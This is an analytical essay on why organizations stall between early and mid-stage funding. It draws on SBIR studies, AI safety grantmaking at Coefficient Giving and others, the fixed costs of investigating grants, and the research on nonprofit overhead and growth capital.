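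The method is weaker than for Phase 1. Many competitions had only one or two applicants for Phase 2, so in the 2019 report Howell compared winners with losers without adjusting for rank. If officials chose the better firms, Phase 2 would look more effective than it was, so this bias cannot explain the disappointing results. The small number of applicants might explain them, because the 2014 estimates are imprecise enough that Phase 2 could have raised the chance of venture capital by as much as 12 points. That would be a substantial effect, but Phase 1's 9 points for $150,000 is still five times as much per dollar as 12 points for $1 million.

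The pool of applicants had also changed, because 37 percent of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2. Howell's interviews suggest four reasons. Some firms had become ineligible by selling more than half of their shares to investors, and some had changed their business plan. Others had found private money and no longer thought the paperwork worthwhile. In some cases, the first test had failed.

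Economists call it adverse selection when the people who accept an offer are worse prospects than those who decline it. Within two years of the first award, 19 percent of the firms that skipped Phase 2 had raised venture capital, compared with 8 percent of those that applied. Howell therefore concludes that Phase 2 lost many of the most promising firms.

Of every 100 Phase 1 winners, about 37 did not apply for Phase 2, and roughly seven of those raised venture capital. Of the 63 that applied, about five raised it. More than half of the firms that raised venture capital therefore skipped Phase 2, but so did about 30 firms that had raised none. Some of those 30 may have found other private money, and others had probably given up on the idea.

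Howell calculates that the $112 million the department spent on 111 Phase 2 awards in 2012 could have paid for about 750 more Phase 1 awards. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* quotes her as suggesting that more one-time grants to small, young firms may be more effective than fewer large grants that support firms through several stages.

But she doesn't recommend abolishing Phase 2. Firms may apply for Phase 1 partly because they hope to win Phase 2, and 750 more awards would have to go to lower-ranked applicants. Phase 2 firms may also be turning a prototype into a product, work that produces few patents.

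Repeated awards are a separate problem. Critics call firms that depend on one award after another "SBIR mills," and seven companies in Howell's data each applied more than 50 times. Each award a firm had already won from the department reduced the effect of a new one on its citation-weighted patents by about 20 percent. The new limit on proposals may help.

The new $30 million awards could reduce adverse selection, because the matching requirement favours firms that investors still want, but those firms are also the most likely to succeed without the award. Some may count an investment they would have raised anyway as the match.

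### When the funder might become a customer

The Energy Department pays for tests but doesn't buy the product, while the Air Force may do both. In its conventional SBIR competitions, the Air Force asks for something specific, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms can propose anything they think the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare the two kinds of competition. Its main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. One of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, works for the Air Force.

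Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a military contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, of raising venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. The effect on venture capital is large, since only about 7 percent of firms in the sample raised any. Winning a conventional award improved none of these outcomes but made firms more likely to win further SBIR awards, which suggests that it kept them dependent on the programme.

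Open competitions attracted younger firms, often from places such as Silicon Valley, and better applicants could have explained the results. But Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that openness still seemed to help among the 507 firms that applied to both kinds of competition. Conventional competitions also led to more innovation when their topics were less specific.

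Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked partly because investors took them as a sign that a very large customer was interested. The defence company Anduril won its first federal contract through an open competition in 2019 and had obtained at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Its success is not typical, but it shows why an investor might care about a small Air Force award.

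This is close to certification, except that the award signals demand rather than technical quality. An investor may believe that the government knows what it wants to buy even while doubting its ability to judge technology.

Narrow topics can work. The Energy Department's competitions were also narrow, and its first awards had large effects. The reason may be that a better solar panel has many possible buyers even if the department chose the topic, while a coating for one kind of aircraft may have only one.

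### Which AI safety work has a cheap test and a next funder

For a small grant to carry an organization across the valley, the money must pay for a test that settles an important doubt, and someone must be ready to pay if the result is good. AI safety work varies on both counts. The following are rough judgements, since nobody has run a study like Howell's in this field:

| Kind of work | What a small grant could show | Who might pay next |
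|---|---|---|
| Tests for hidden abilities | Whether the test finds an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model | Developers, governments, investors, philanthropies |
| Software that monitors AI agents | How many staged attacks it catches, and how many false alarms it raises | Businesses that use AI, investors |
| Interpretability | Whether a method can predict or correct a model's behaviour | Developers, investors, research funds |
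| Theory about far more capable systems | Very little, because the systems don't exist yet | Research funds, philanthropies |
| Training programmes | Whether good people apply and finish the course | Philanthropies |
| Policy research | Whether officials read it and ask for more | Philanthropies |

The first three most resemble Howell's energy companies. A team could hide an ability in a small model, check whether its own test detects it, and have a clear answer within six months for perhaps $150,000. But unlike a solar cell, which will still work next year, a test that works on today's models may fail on the next generation. Safety companies may therefore have to prove their technology again with each new model, and investors will want to know who pays for that.

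A training programme can prove less with its first grant. A pilot course can show that 30 good people want to attend, but funders have to wait several years to learn whether those people will do useful research. The lack of proof may therefore last well into the middle stage. The same is true of much policy research.

Other safety companies besides Apollo have found investors. Goodfire, which makes interpretability software, announced a $50 million round in April 2025, and Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, announced $80 million in funding that September. These sums are many times larger than a Phase 2 award. An evaluation or security company with a convincing prototype may therefore be able to skip the middle stage, though a few large rounds don't show what share of good prototypes find an investor.

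Government research funds mostly pay for work that comes before the valley of death. The average grant from the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, is at most £450,000. A grant of that size could pay for a good deal of research, including the tests in the table, but it doesn't commit the British government to buying anything afterwards. An open competition like the Air Force's might attract more private investment if the agency running it also had a budget for buying the best tools.

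Laws can also create customers. Illinois's SB 315, for example, creates demand for audits of AI developers. Such laws help safety companies more if auditors must examine technical evidence about what a model can do, because a company with a proven test would then have something to sell. If auditors only have to check whether a developer followed its own written procedures, an ordinary audit firm could do the job, and better tests for deception would have no new buyer. Few developers build the most advanced models, so even compulsory audits might support only a handful of auditors.

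The valley of death is therefore a plausible explanation of funding gaps for companies that haven't yet tested their technology, but a weaker one for those that have. Nonprofits often can't show quickly or clearly that their work succeeds, and they have no investors to turn to once they do. A good result can still persuade a philanthropy if someone there has time to read it.

### What Phase 2 suggests about a mid-stage fund

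Howell found that Phase 1 awards had a larger effect than the bigger Phase 2 awards. A Phase 1 award is about the size of a generous first grant to an AI safety team, while a Phase 2 award is close to what a mid-stage organization spends in a year. A philanthropist might therefore conclude that AI safety needs more first grants and no special fund for mid-stage organizations.

A mid-stage fund could also face adverse selection. After a successful first year, an evaluation company might raise venture capital, and a research nonprofit might get a large grant from Coefficient Giving or, like Timaeus, merge with a richer organization. The fund would then choose from the rest. If few of its grantees grew, it might blame the size of its grants when the real reason was that the strongest candidates had never applied.

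But the evidence from Phase 2 is a poor guide for nonprofits. The best firms in Howell's study could turn to venture capital instead of the government, while a nonprofit's main alternative may be a single large funder that hasn't examined it. In that case, the candidates left for a mid-stage fund would include good organizations that nobody had looked at, as well as weak ones that others had rejected.

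The organizations that investors like most also may not be the ones a philanthropist should most want to fund. A company that can raise $20 million privately doesn't need a grant, and a group that publishes its tests for free may be worth more to the public than to any investor. If the strongest commercial candidates get their funding elsewhere, the fund can support those with no other source of money. It would have a bigger problem if the best nonprofits also got their funding elsewhere, because there might then be no gap for it to fill.

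Some of Phase 2's problems came from its rules, which a new fund need not copy. The new fund could let grantees change their plans, accept companies that have already sold shares, and ask for a short update instead of a new application that takes two months to write. It could also decide before the first grant runs out, so that a good team doesn't have to choose between waiting for the fund and taking money from a faster investor.

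The fund should also ask recipients of first grants who never apply to it why they didn't. If most have found money elsewhere, the middle stage is probably less of an obstacle than it looks. If most have closed or still depend on one small grant after another, that would be better evidence of a gap than the fund's own applications could provide.

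## The fixed cost of examining a grant: why middling sums are skipped

A nonprofit with good results may go unfunded if nobody at a prospective funder has time to look at them. Before a large philanthropy approves a grant, someone usually has to read the plan, question the founders, call people who know their work, check the budget and write a recommendation. This takes about as long for a $300,000 request as for a $3 million one, so a short-staffed funder has a reason to prefer the larger request.

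Funders still have work to do after approving a grant. Jay K, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a funder's legal risk and running costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of grants, whatever their size. Grants to individuals, to other countries or with special restrictions cost more to administer. A young organization may therefore take more work than an established one, even though it asks for less.

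### What an investigation costs

The overhead on a grant is the cost of investigating it divided by its size. Suppose a grantmaker costs the funder $500,000 a year, including a share of the managers, lawyers and rent, and completes 25 investigations in that time. Each investigation then costs $20,000, which is 6.7 percent of a $300,000 grant but 0.7 percent of a $3 million grant. If the funder investigates three requests for each one it approves, the figures rise to 20 percent and 2 percent.

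By this measure, the smallest grants should be the hardest to get. But small funders skip most of the work, because they lose little when a project fails. Suppose a quick check costs $500 and lets a fifth of the money go to projects that achieve nothing, while a full investigation cuts the waste to a twentieth. The cost of each method, including the waste, is:

quick check = $500 + 0.20 × T

full investigation = $20,000 + 0.05 × T

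The two are equal when T is $130,000. As a share of the grant, they come to:

| Size of grant | Quick check | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 23% | 105% |
| $130,000 | 20% | 20% |
| $800,000 | 20% | 8% |
| $3 million | 20% | 6% |

These inputs are assumptions, but other plausible numbers give the same pattern. Whichever method is cheaper, its cost per dollar granted falls as grants get larger, so an $800,000 grant justifies a funder's effort better than a $20,000 one. The cost of investigation alone therefore can't create a gap in the middle. A gap appears only if the funders who rely on quick checks stop at a certain size and the funders who investigate fully are too busy to consider grants that small.

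### When staff time is scarce

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team and wrote the May 2026 post about grantmakers, said a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If that person completes 25 investigations (again an assumption) and all lead to grants, the average grant has to be $1.2 million to reach $30 million and $4 million to reach $100 million.

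In an advertisement for the same hiring round, Coefficient Giving gives a lower figure, saying that each grantmaker is responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year, though many direct over $50 million in their first year. At $10 million, the average grant would be $400,000, and mid-sized grants would be normal. An average of $1.2 million also leaves room for them, since 20 grants of $500,000 and five of $4 million total $30 million.

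Even so, every mid-sized investigation takes time that could have gone to a larger grant. Suppose the funder's money does one unit of good per dollar in its next best use, and a grantmaker has two weeks to investigate either a $3 million project or an $800,000 one. If the larger project does 1.5 units per dollar, funding it adds a net 1.5 million units. The smaller project would have to do about 2.9 units per dollar to add as much. If it did 2.5, it would be much better value for money, but the grantmaker would still do more good by investigating the larger one.

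The pressure to make larger grants increases when a funder's money grows faster than its staff. Coefficient Giving expects its AI safety commitments to nearly triple in 2026. To keep its average grant the same size, it would have to make nearly three times as many grants. Instead, the average has nearly doubled, even excluding the grant to Resolution.

An organization can ease the problem by asking for several years of funding. A team that spends $800,000 a year can request $2.4 million for three years, and the funder has to investigate it only once. Coefficient's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, but they had already funded it for four years. A funder may be less willing to make a long commitment to a team it barely knows.

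### The same problem in lending

Lenders and investors have fixed costs too, which is one explanation for the missing middle in finance. Suppose a bank spends $2,000 examining and monitoring a one-year loan. Recovering this adds 20 percentage points to the interest rate on a $10,000 loan but only one point on a $200,000 loan. Grameen Bank's group lending reduced this cost for very small loans, because neighbours had a reason to check on each other. A miller who wants $50,000 for a machine is unlikely to find neighbours willing to guarantee a loan of that size.

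Investment funds set minimum investment sizes for the same reason. A $50 million fund with enough staff to choose and supervise 20 companies has to put an average of $2.5 million into each, so it will probably turn away a firm that needs $300,000, however good the firm is. The fund could hire more people, but their salaries would come out of its investors' returns.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, publishes the best-known estimate of how much credit smaller firms lack. IFC's *MSME Finance Gap* (2025) puts the shortfall at $5.7 trillion for formal firms with fewer than 250 employees in 119 developing countries. The figure is for 2019, but SME Finance Forum's *IFC* (2026) still gives it as current, and puts the total at $8 trillion including informal businesses.

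IFC's researchers made the estimate in three steps. First, they calculated how much firms of different sizes, ages and industries borrow relative to their sales in ten rich countries with well-developed credit markets, using more than 800,000 observations from 2011 to 2015. An established manufacturer with 20 to 49 workers, for example, owed 21 cents for each dollar of yearly sales. Second, they applied these ratios to the sales of similar firms in developing countries, so they assumed that an established manufacturer of that size with $1 million in sales needed $210,000 of debt. This gave a potential demand of $10.3 trillion. Third, they subtracted the $4.6 trillion that lenders had actually supplied.

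The result is an estimate of how much more these firms might borrow if their countries had the laws, credit records and economic stability of rich countries, not of the value of good loans that banks turn down today. The method assumes that rich countries have no gap. China accounts for 45 percent of the total.

IFC's estimate of the credit shortage is also weak evidence about the fixed cost of examining a loan. IFC attributes the shortage to several causes, including poor information, a lack of collateral, volatile cash flows and burdensome regulation, and its method can't separate their effects. The total covers everything from tiny workshops to firms with more than 200 workers, so it doesn't show that mid-sized firms are worse off than the smallest ones. The surveys behind the estimate suggest that about 40 percent of these firms are short of credit to some degree.

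### Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers

In AI safety, the main evidence that staff time is scarce comes from Coefficient, the largest funder. It wrote in its advertisement that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding," and that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. It also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones.

Coefficient Giving closed its request for proposals on AI governance in January 2026 so its staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field. This made it harder for mid-stage policy groups to get Coefficient's attention if it didn't already know them.

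But the decision doesn't fit the simplest version of the fixed-cost argument. Muehlhauser says that designing a new organization and recruiting its founder takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or answering an application. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a Coefficient job advertisement, makes the same comparison. A funder that only wanted to save staff time would have kept the open call and stopped looking for founders. Coefficient evidently thinks the new organizations are worth the extra work. Existing mid-stage groups therefore compete for its attention with large renewals, which take little time per dollar, and with new projects, which take a lot of time but which Coefficient values more.

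Coefficient made many of these statements while trying to persuade people to apply for jobs. 80,000 Hours' guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that new donations may take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. However, Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, and the guide's writer used to work for Coefficient.

Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who also gives away money as a Manifund regrantor, doubts that grantmakers are so scarce. He estimates that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and that about 50 people make grants in the field full time, or one for every 28 workers. If the average organization has ten staff, that is fewer than three organizations per grantmaker. A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 is probably too low and that the number of people who could join the field with funding matters more,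 but this did not convince Abramovitch.

His ratio also leaves out the time funders spend assessing applicants they reject. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications. The programme turned down some good ideas because the evaluators couldn't examine them closely enough to feel comfortable.

The shortage of grantmakers is partly a choice. Muehlhauser says Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned because few applicants meet its standard and its managers have little time to train new hires. After the spring round, an anonymous commenter posted what appears to be Coefficient's rejection email, which mentions more than 1,500 applications. Coefficient could accept slightly weaker candidates or, as another commenter suggested, hire more managers. Poor grantmakers may do more harm than good, but a high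 hiring standard also makes more organizations wait.

### Whether known organizations are short of money

Alexander questioned whether grantmakers could be the main constraint, because he could immediately name five organizations that could each put another $10 million to good use. He listed Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, though he said he had not thought the list through. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop doing it if it doesn't.

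Muehlhauser did not discuss the five organizations, but gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly may still need money:

| Reason | Would more staff at Coefficient help? |
|---|---|
| The group wants to rely less on Coefficient, but other donors' money is scarcer | No |
| It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard | No |
| It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months | Yes |
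| It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate a renewal or expansion | Yes |

Muehlhauser added that Alexander might not have heard about a large grant that Coefficient had just approved. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the previous year.

Only the last two reasons support the fixed-cost explanation, and Muehlhauser didn't say how common each one was. Also, $10 million is not a middling sum. If fixed costs were the main obstacle, requests of this size should be among the first that Coefficient examines. Smaller requests may be waiting even longer, or many of the large ones may fall short of Coefficient's standard. The exchange is therefore better evidence that Coefficient is generally short of staff than that it neglects mid-sized grants.

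Muehlhauser said the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators mostly respond to applications, while his new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and finding founders. He also wondered whether grantmakers with more time and information would have made the same choices. A commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would take little effort and would let the fund distinguish groups that Coefficient had examined and rejected from those it hadn't got round to. Without that information, other funders may take Coefficient's silence as a bad sign.

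### Cheaper ways to examine a grant

The most direct remedy is to investigate less. Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Julian Hazell, who was a grantmaker on Muehlhauser's team, has the impression that AI safety funders in general investigate less rigorously than they did a year ago.

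If an investigation took one week instead of two, a grantmaker could complete 50 a year, and the average grant needed to give away $30 million a year would fall from $1.2 million to $600,000. But if the target rose to $100 million at the same time, the average would have to be $2 million. Faster work helps mid-stage organizations only if the funder uses some of the saved time to look at smaller requests.

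Regranting saves time because many regrantors already know the field. Ethan Perez, a Manifund regrantor, gave $100,000 to the research group Forethought because its work had shaped his own research. He needed much less time to judge the group than a stranger would have. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant.

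Few of these grants help organizations in the middle. In the cycle from spring 2025 to summer 2026, only Forethought received more than $300,000 from regrantors, and its $365,000 came from five of them. The next largest recipient, Lyptus Research, got $150,000. Manifund hopes to give its most proven regrantors starting budgets of $200,000 each, so four of them would have to give their entire starting budgets to one organization to provide $800,000.

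Manifund argues that its $143,000 for Timaeus has paid for the whole programme, treating the money as if it had bought shares that the later grant to Resolution would have made worth $7.6 million. But the later grant is a cost to another donor, and Resolution's research may not succeed. The example is better evidence that regrantors can find teams that larger funders later want to support.

With pooled evaluation, several donors rely on one investigation. If three funders each spend $20,000 examining the same $800,000 request, they spend $60,000 in total. If one examines it and the others spend $2,000 each reading the report, the total falls to $24,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to this model and already makes many mid-sized grants, so pooled evaluation is the most promising of these approaches for mid-stage organizations. But a single mistake can deprive a good group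 of several donors' support, whereas separate investigations would give it several chances.

A shared database might save less. *Find funding fast* reports that the organizers of grantmaking.ai want to collect each project's funding needs, track record, references and endorsements in one place. Applicants would no longer have to answer the same questions repeatedly, but a funder considering $800,000 would still want to judge the founders for itself. So far, the organizers have tested the idea only with small grants. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, their first round offered $5,000 to $50,000 and promised decisions by July 28, 15 days after the priority deadline. A better test would compare how quickly large funders answer groups with complete profiles and similar groups without them.

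### How far the explanation holds

The explanation is most convincing for a nonprofit that has outgrown small grants but is new to the large funders. Small funders may have asked it very little, so a large funder has to investigate it almost from scratch. Renewing a large grant can be much quicker. A funder that weighs the investigation against only the first $800,000 will therefore undervalue it, because what the funder learns will also help it decide on later, larger grants.

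Investors already have a financial reason to think this way. Examining an AI safety company might cost as much as examining a nonprofit, but the cost is easy to justify if $800,000 buys shares that could be worth $20 million. Fixed costs are therefore less likely to stop investors from backing a company with good growth prospects. They could still be a serious obstacle for a small testing firm that expects steady but modest profits.

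For nonprofits, one could test this explanation by watching Coefficient as it hires more people. If staff time is the main obstacle, requests between $300,000 and $3 million should get faster answers, Coefficient should investigate a larger share of them, and it might reopen its call for AI governance proposals. A fall in the average response time for all grants would not be enough evidence, because quick approvals of $10 million grants to famous applicants could account for all of it.

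Funders could also record whether they rejected each request after investigating it or because they lacked time to, and publish the totals by request size. If Coefficient doubled its staff and examined twice as many mid-sized requests but still funded very few, the obstacle would be its standard for grants, and hiring more grantmakers would do little to close the gap.

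## Grants that pay for services but not for growth: why nonprofits stall

A nonprofit can also stall after a funder has vetted and approved it. Most grants pay for a named project or a service, such as tutoring a certain number of children. But a growing organization has to hire managers, buy software and build reserves before the income from its larger programme arrives, and few grants cover these costs. A nonprofit may therefore run out of cash in the year it wins its largest grants.

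### A charity that doubles its programme

Suppose a tutoring charity spends $800,000 a year on direct costs, such as tutors and books. Its grants cover these costs plus 10 percent, or $80,000, for overhead (costs that no single programme causes, such as the director's salary and bookkeeping). Its actual overhead is $130,000. Individual donors give another $60,000, which the charity can spend on anything. It ends the year with a $10,000 surplus and $150,000 in the bank.

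The funders like the results and agree to pay for twice as many children. Direct costs and grants both double. But the director can no longer supervise every tutor herself, so the charity hires a programme manager, a part-time finance manager and a part-time fundraiser, who together cost $200,000 a year. It also spends a one-off $80,000 on recruitment, training and better software. Its funders pay for each quarter after it ends, so at the end of the year they owe the charity $440,000 instead of $220,000.

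| Thousands of dollars | Before | Year of growth | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 880 | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| Other donations | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Direct costs | −800 | −1,600 | −1,600 |
| Overhead | −130 | −330 | −330 |
| One-time costs | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| Surplus or deficit | 10 | −190 | 10 |
| Increase in unpaid grants | 0 | −220 | 0 |
| Change in cash | 10 | −410 | 10 |
| Cash at year end | 150 | −260 | −250 |

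Every grant covers its direct costs, but the charity's cash falls by $410,000. It started with only $150,000, so it would miss payroll before the year ended. If it survived, the new fundraiser would bring in enough donations for it to break even the following year, but it would still be $250,000 short.

Late payment accounts for more than half of the $410,000. The funders could fix that at little cost by paying in advance, or a bank might lend against the signed grant agreements. Another $110,000 is overhead that the larger programme needs every year. Grants that allowed about 17 percent for overhead instead of 10 would have covered it. The last $80,000 is the one-time cost of growing. A loan would be a poor way to cover the combined $190,000 deficit, because a charity with a surplus of $10,000 a year would need 19 years to repay it, even without interest.

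### Cash that an organization can't use

A nonprofit may have a healthy bank balance and still be unable to pay for growth, because donors have often restricted the cash to another purpose. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Clara Miller, who ran the Nonprofit Finance Fund, a lender to nonprofits, contrasts this with a business, which can spend its cash on whatever it needs most.

Miller gives the example of a theatre company with $1 million in yearly revenue and a cash reserve of $200,000, which it uses to prepare its shows before it sells tickets. A donor gives it a $1 million endowment for experimental productions, on condition that it raises another $1 million for the same purpose. At a 5 percent return, the first gift produces $50,000 a year, about half the cost of one employee. The theatre has to pay for the matching campaign from its unrestricted money and finance the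 additional, riskier shows from the same reserve. Even with the match, it gets $100,000 a year that it can spend only on experimental shows. The theatre has far more assets than before, but it may have less money for its ordinary work.

Businesses often plan to lose money for several years while they grow, covering the losses with earlier profits or investors' money. Nonprofits find this harder, partly because funders discourage surpluses. A foundation may ask why it should give to a group that already has money left over. In the example above, a director who had saved $400,000 for expansion might have had more trouble winning the grants that made expansion possible.

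Funders have reasons to restrict grants. A donor who cares about experimental work may have no interest in a theatre company's other shows, and a funder that doesn't trust a group's judgement can at least make sure its money goes to work it approves of. But a funder can restrict a grant to a project without paying the project's full cost.

### The argument about overhead

According to *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009), funders underpay for overhead because nonprofits underreport its cost. In this account, funders expect unrealistically low overhead, and nonprofits feel pressure to meet that expectation, so they spend too little on overhead and report even less than they spend. The next funder sees the low figures and expects the same.

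Foundations typically allowed 10 to 15 percent of each grant for indirect costs, so the allowance in the tutoring example was only slightly below the usual range. At 15 percent, the tutoring charity could have covered its yearly overhead, but not its one-time costs or the late payments. Some grants cost more to administer than they allow for. One nonprofit calculated that its staff's work on reports for a government grant cost about 31 percent of the grant's value, while the funder allowed 13 percent for all indirect costs.

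Gregory and Howard closely studied four youth charities, which reported overhead of 13 to 22 percent but actually spent 17 to 35 percent. The sample is small, and both writers worked for Bridgespan, a consultancy that advises nonprofits on how to grow. But they also cite a study of more than 220,000 tax returns, in which over a third of the organizations claimed to have spent nothing on fundraising and one in eight reported no management or general expenses. Many of these claims must be false, so a funder can't learn what overhead normally costs by comparing reported figures.

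Underspending can also prevent a nonprofit from proving it deserves more money. At one network of youth programmes, staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand. A portfolio manager at the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation told Gregory and Howard that many funders want strong data on results before they give general support, but organizations need that support to collect the data.

A later article, also called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, tested whether higher overhead leads to better results, using data on American arts and cultural nonprofits from 2008 to 2018. It found an inverted U, in which results improved as the share spent on overhead rose to a certain point and then got worse. This supports the view that a nonprofit can spend too little on overhead, but also that it can spend too much. Better results may also lead to higher overhead, since a museum that attracts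 more visitors can afford a larger office. The best share for museums and orchestras is also weak evidence of the right share for a group with four researchers.

### Paying to build an organization

Higher overhead rates would not have paid the tutoring charity's one-time costs. Writers on nonprofit growth have therefore argued that some funders should act more like investors. The best-known version of this argument is "Virtuous Capital", a 1997 *Harvard Business Review* article by Letts, Ryan and Grossman. As The Insider's Guide to Grantmaking's *Philanthropy as Social Venture Capital* summarizes it, foundations usually choose a grant for a programme's merits and hope the programme will later spread. Letts, Ryan and Grossman wanted them to borrow methods from venture capital instead.

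In 1995 the five American states with the most foundations accounted for over 35,000 grants, and only 5.2 percent of these ran for longer than a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venturing a Bet on Giving*. This figure may overstate how unstable funding was, because a foundation can renew a one-year grant repeatedly. But a director who doesn't know whether a grant will be renewed can't safely sign a three-year lease or promise a finance manager a permanent job.

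People who knew both fields objected to the comparison with venture capital. One, with years of experience in each, argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venture Capital and Philanthropy* (1999) that the differences are more than cosmetic and that an investor's tools will not work in philanthropy. One obvious difference is how the funding ends. A venture capitalist plans to sell the shares, and a rising price shows that other people value the company. A foundation has nothing to sell, so it has to persuade another donor to take over a cost.

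George Overholser, who had worked in business before advising nonprofits, tried to define an equivalent of the investor's exit. His *Nonprofit Growth Capital* distinguishes between buying from an organization and building it. A donor who pays for 100 tutoring sessions is buying, as a parent would be. A donor who pays for the charity to open in a new city is building, and may have to cover losses until enough buyers appear. He defines growth capital as money that "covers the deficits a firm incurs en route to sustainability". It differs from working capital, the cash an organization always needs because bills and income arrive at different times. In the tutoring example, late payments created a need for working capital, and the remaining shortfall was the kind of deficit growth capital covers.

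An organization reaches "take-off" when its ordinary income reliably covers its ordinary costs. Overholser illustrates this with an invented nonprofit:

| Thousands of dollars | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People served (number) | 50 | 253 | 645 | 705 | 725 |
| Ordinary income | 10 | 110 | 505 | 619 | 632 |
| Ordinary costs | 200 | 240 | 581 | 617 | 631 |
| Surplus or deficit | −190 | −130 | −76 | 2 | 1 |
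| Growth capital received | 400 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Investors put in $430,000, which Overholser treats as the cost of building the organization. The deficits add up to $396,000, so about $34,000 remained at take-off and could serve as a small reserve.

Normal nonprofit accounts would hide this, because they record the $400,000 as revenue like any other income. If the nonprofit had kept losing $190,000 a year and found a new donor to cover the loss each time, its accounts could still have shown rising revenue. Each donor would think it had helped a successful group expand, when the donors were taking turns covering its losses. Overholser also heard the head of one nonprofit announce that a growth grant had met the year's revenue goal, so it was time to focus on other things. With separate accounts, the grant would have made finding regular income more urgent.

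The method depends on deciding which income is ordinary. Overholser includes one-time grants if the nonprofit can reliably replace them with similar ones. Managers who want to look successful have a reason to be optimistic about replacing them, and a new organization has no record to check their claims against. Overholser also had a service to sell, since he founded the division of the Nonprofit Finance Fund that developed the method to help charities raise money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Accounting Service Helps Charities Raise Growth Funds, for a Price* (2007). A funder can still use the distinction without buying the service, by asking who will pay the nonprofit's costs after the grant ends.

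A later article in Stanford Social Innovation Review uses the term "stagnation chasm" for the gap between a successful pilot and wide use, where proven ideas stall. Most grants and investments for social innovations were between $50,000 and $500,000, and nonprofit grants usually lasted one to three years. Better technology, senior staff and stronger infrastructure cost more than that and rarely produce immediate results. The article is based on ten innovations, including microfinance, that eventually spread, so it can't show how many good ideas never did. One of the organizations behind the article, Tides, helps nonprofits grow.

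### Which nonprofits grew large

Foster and Fine (2007), in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, looked for American nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that were founded since 1970 and had reached $50 million in yearly revenue by 2003. More than 200,000 nonprofits had opened in that period, and 144 qualified, or about one in 1,400. Most of the others had probably never tried to become so large, so that ratio is not a failure rate.

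They had good financial data for 110 of the 144. Of these, 101 got most of their money from one type of source, and on average that source supplied just over 90 percent of the total. (The published list names a dominant source for 102, a discrepancy too small to matter.) Bridgespan has since repeated the exercise twice. Bradach and Kim (2016), in *Why More Nonprofits Are Getting Bigger*, counted 201 nonprofits of this size founded between 1975 and 2008, and again more than 90 percent had a dominant source. The newest count, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2024, covers those founded since 1990:

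| | 2007 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits with at least $50 million in revenue | 144 | 297 |
| With one dominant source | 101 of 110 | 269 of 297 |
| Government | 40% | 40% |
| Fees and other earned income | 33% | 30% |
| Corporations | 19% | 14% |
| Foundations (2024: and large individual gifts) | 2% | 12% |
| Individuals (2024: gifts up to $10,000) | 6% | 3% |

The percentages are shares of the nonprofits that had a dominant funding source. Much of the corporate support is food, medicine and other goods rather than cash. The rise from 144 to 297 overstates growth in the number of large nonprofits, because the $50 million threshold was not adjusted for inflation.

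Foundations were the main funding source for only two nonprofits in 2007, while foundations and large donors were the main source for 33 in 2024. The 2024 category is broader, but this probably explains little of the increase, since Foster and Fine found that the nonprofits in their study funded mainly by individual donations relied on small gifts. Of the 33, 28 were at least ten years old, and all but one of those had already depended on philanthropy a decade earlier. Philanthropy can therefore support a large organization for a long time, though this is still uncommon.

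Foundations are rarely the main funders of large nonprofits, partly because they have little money compared with governments and paying customers. In the fields that Foster and Fine studied, foundations supplied about 5 percent of nonprofits' income. Even if they had treated large and small nonprofits alike, they could have been the main source of income for only a small share of them.

### The problem with studying only winners

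Foster and Fine advise ambitious nonprofits to concentrate on one type of funding source. But they studied only organizations that had grown, so they couldn't compare the success rates of nonprofits that did and didn't concentrate.

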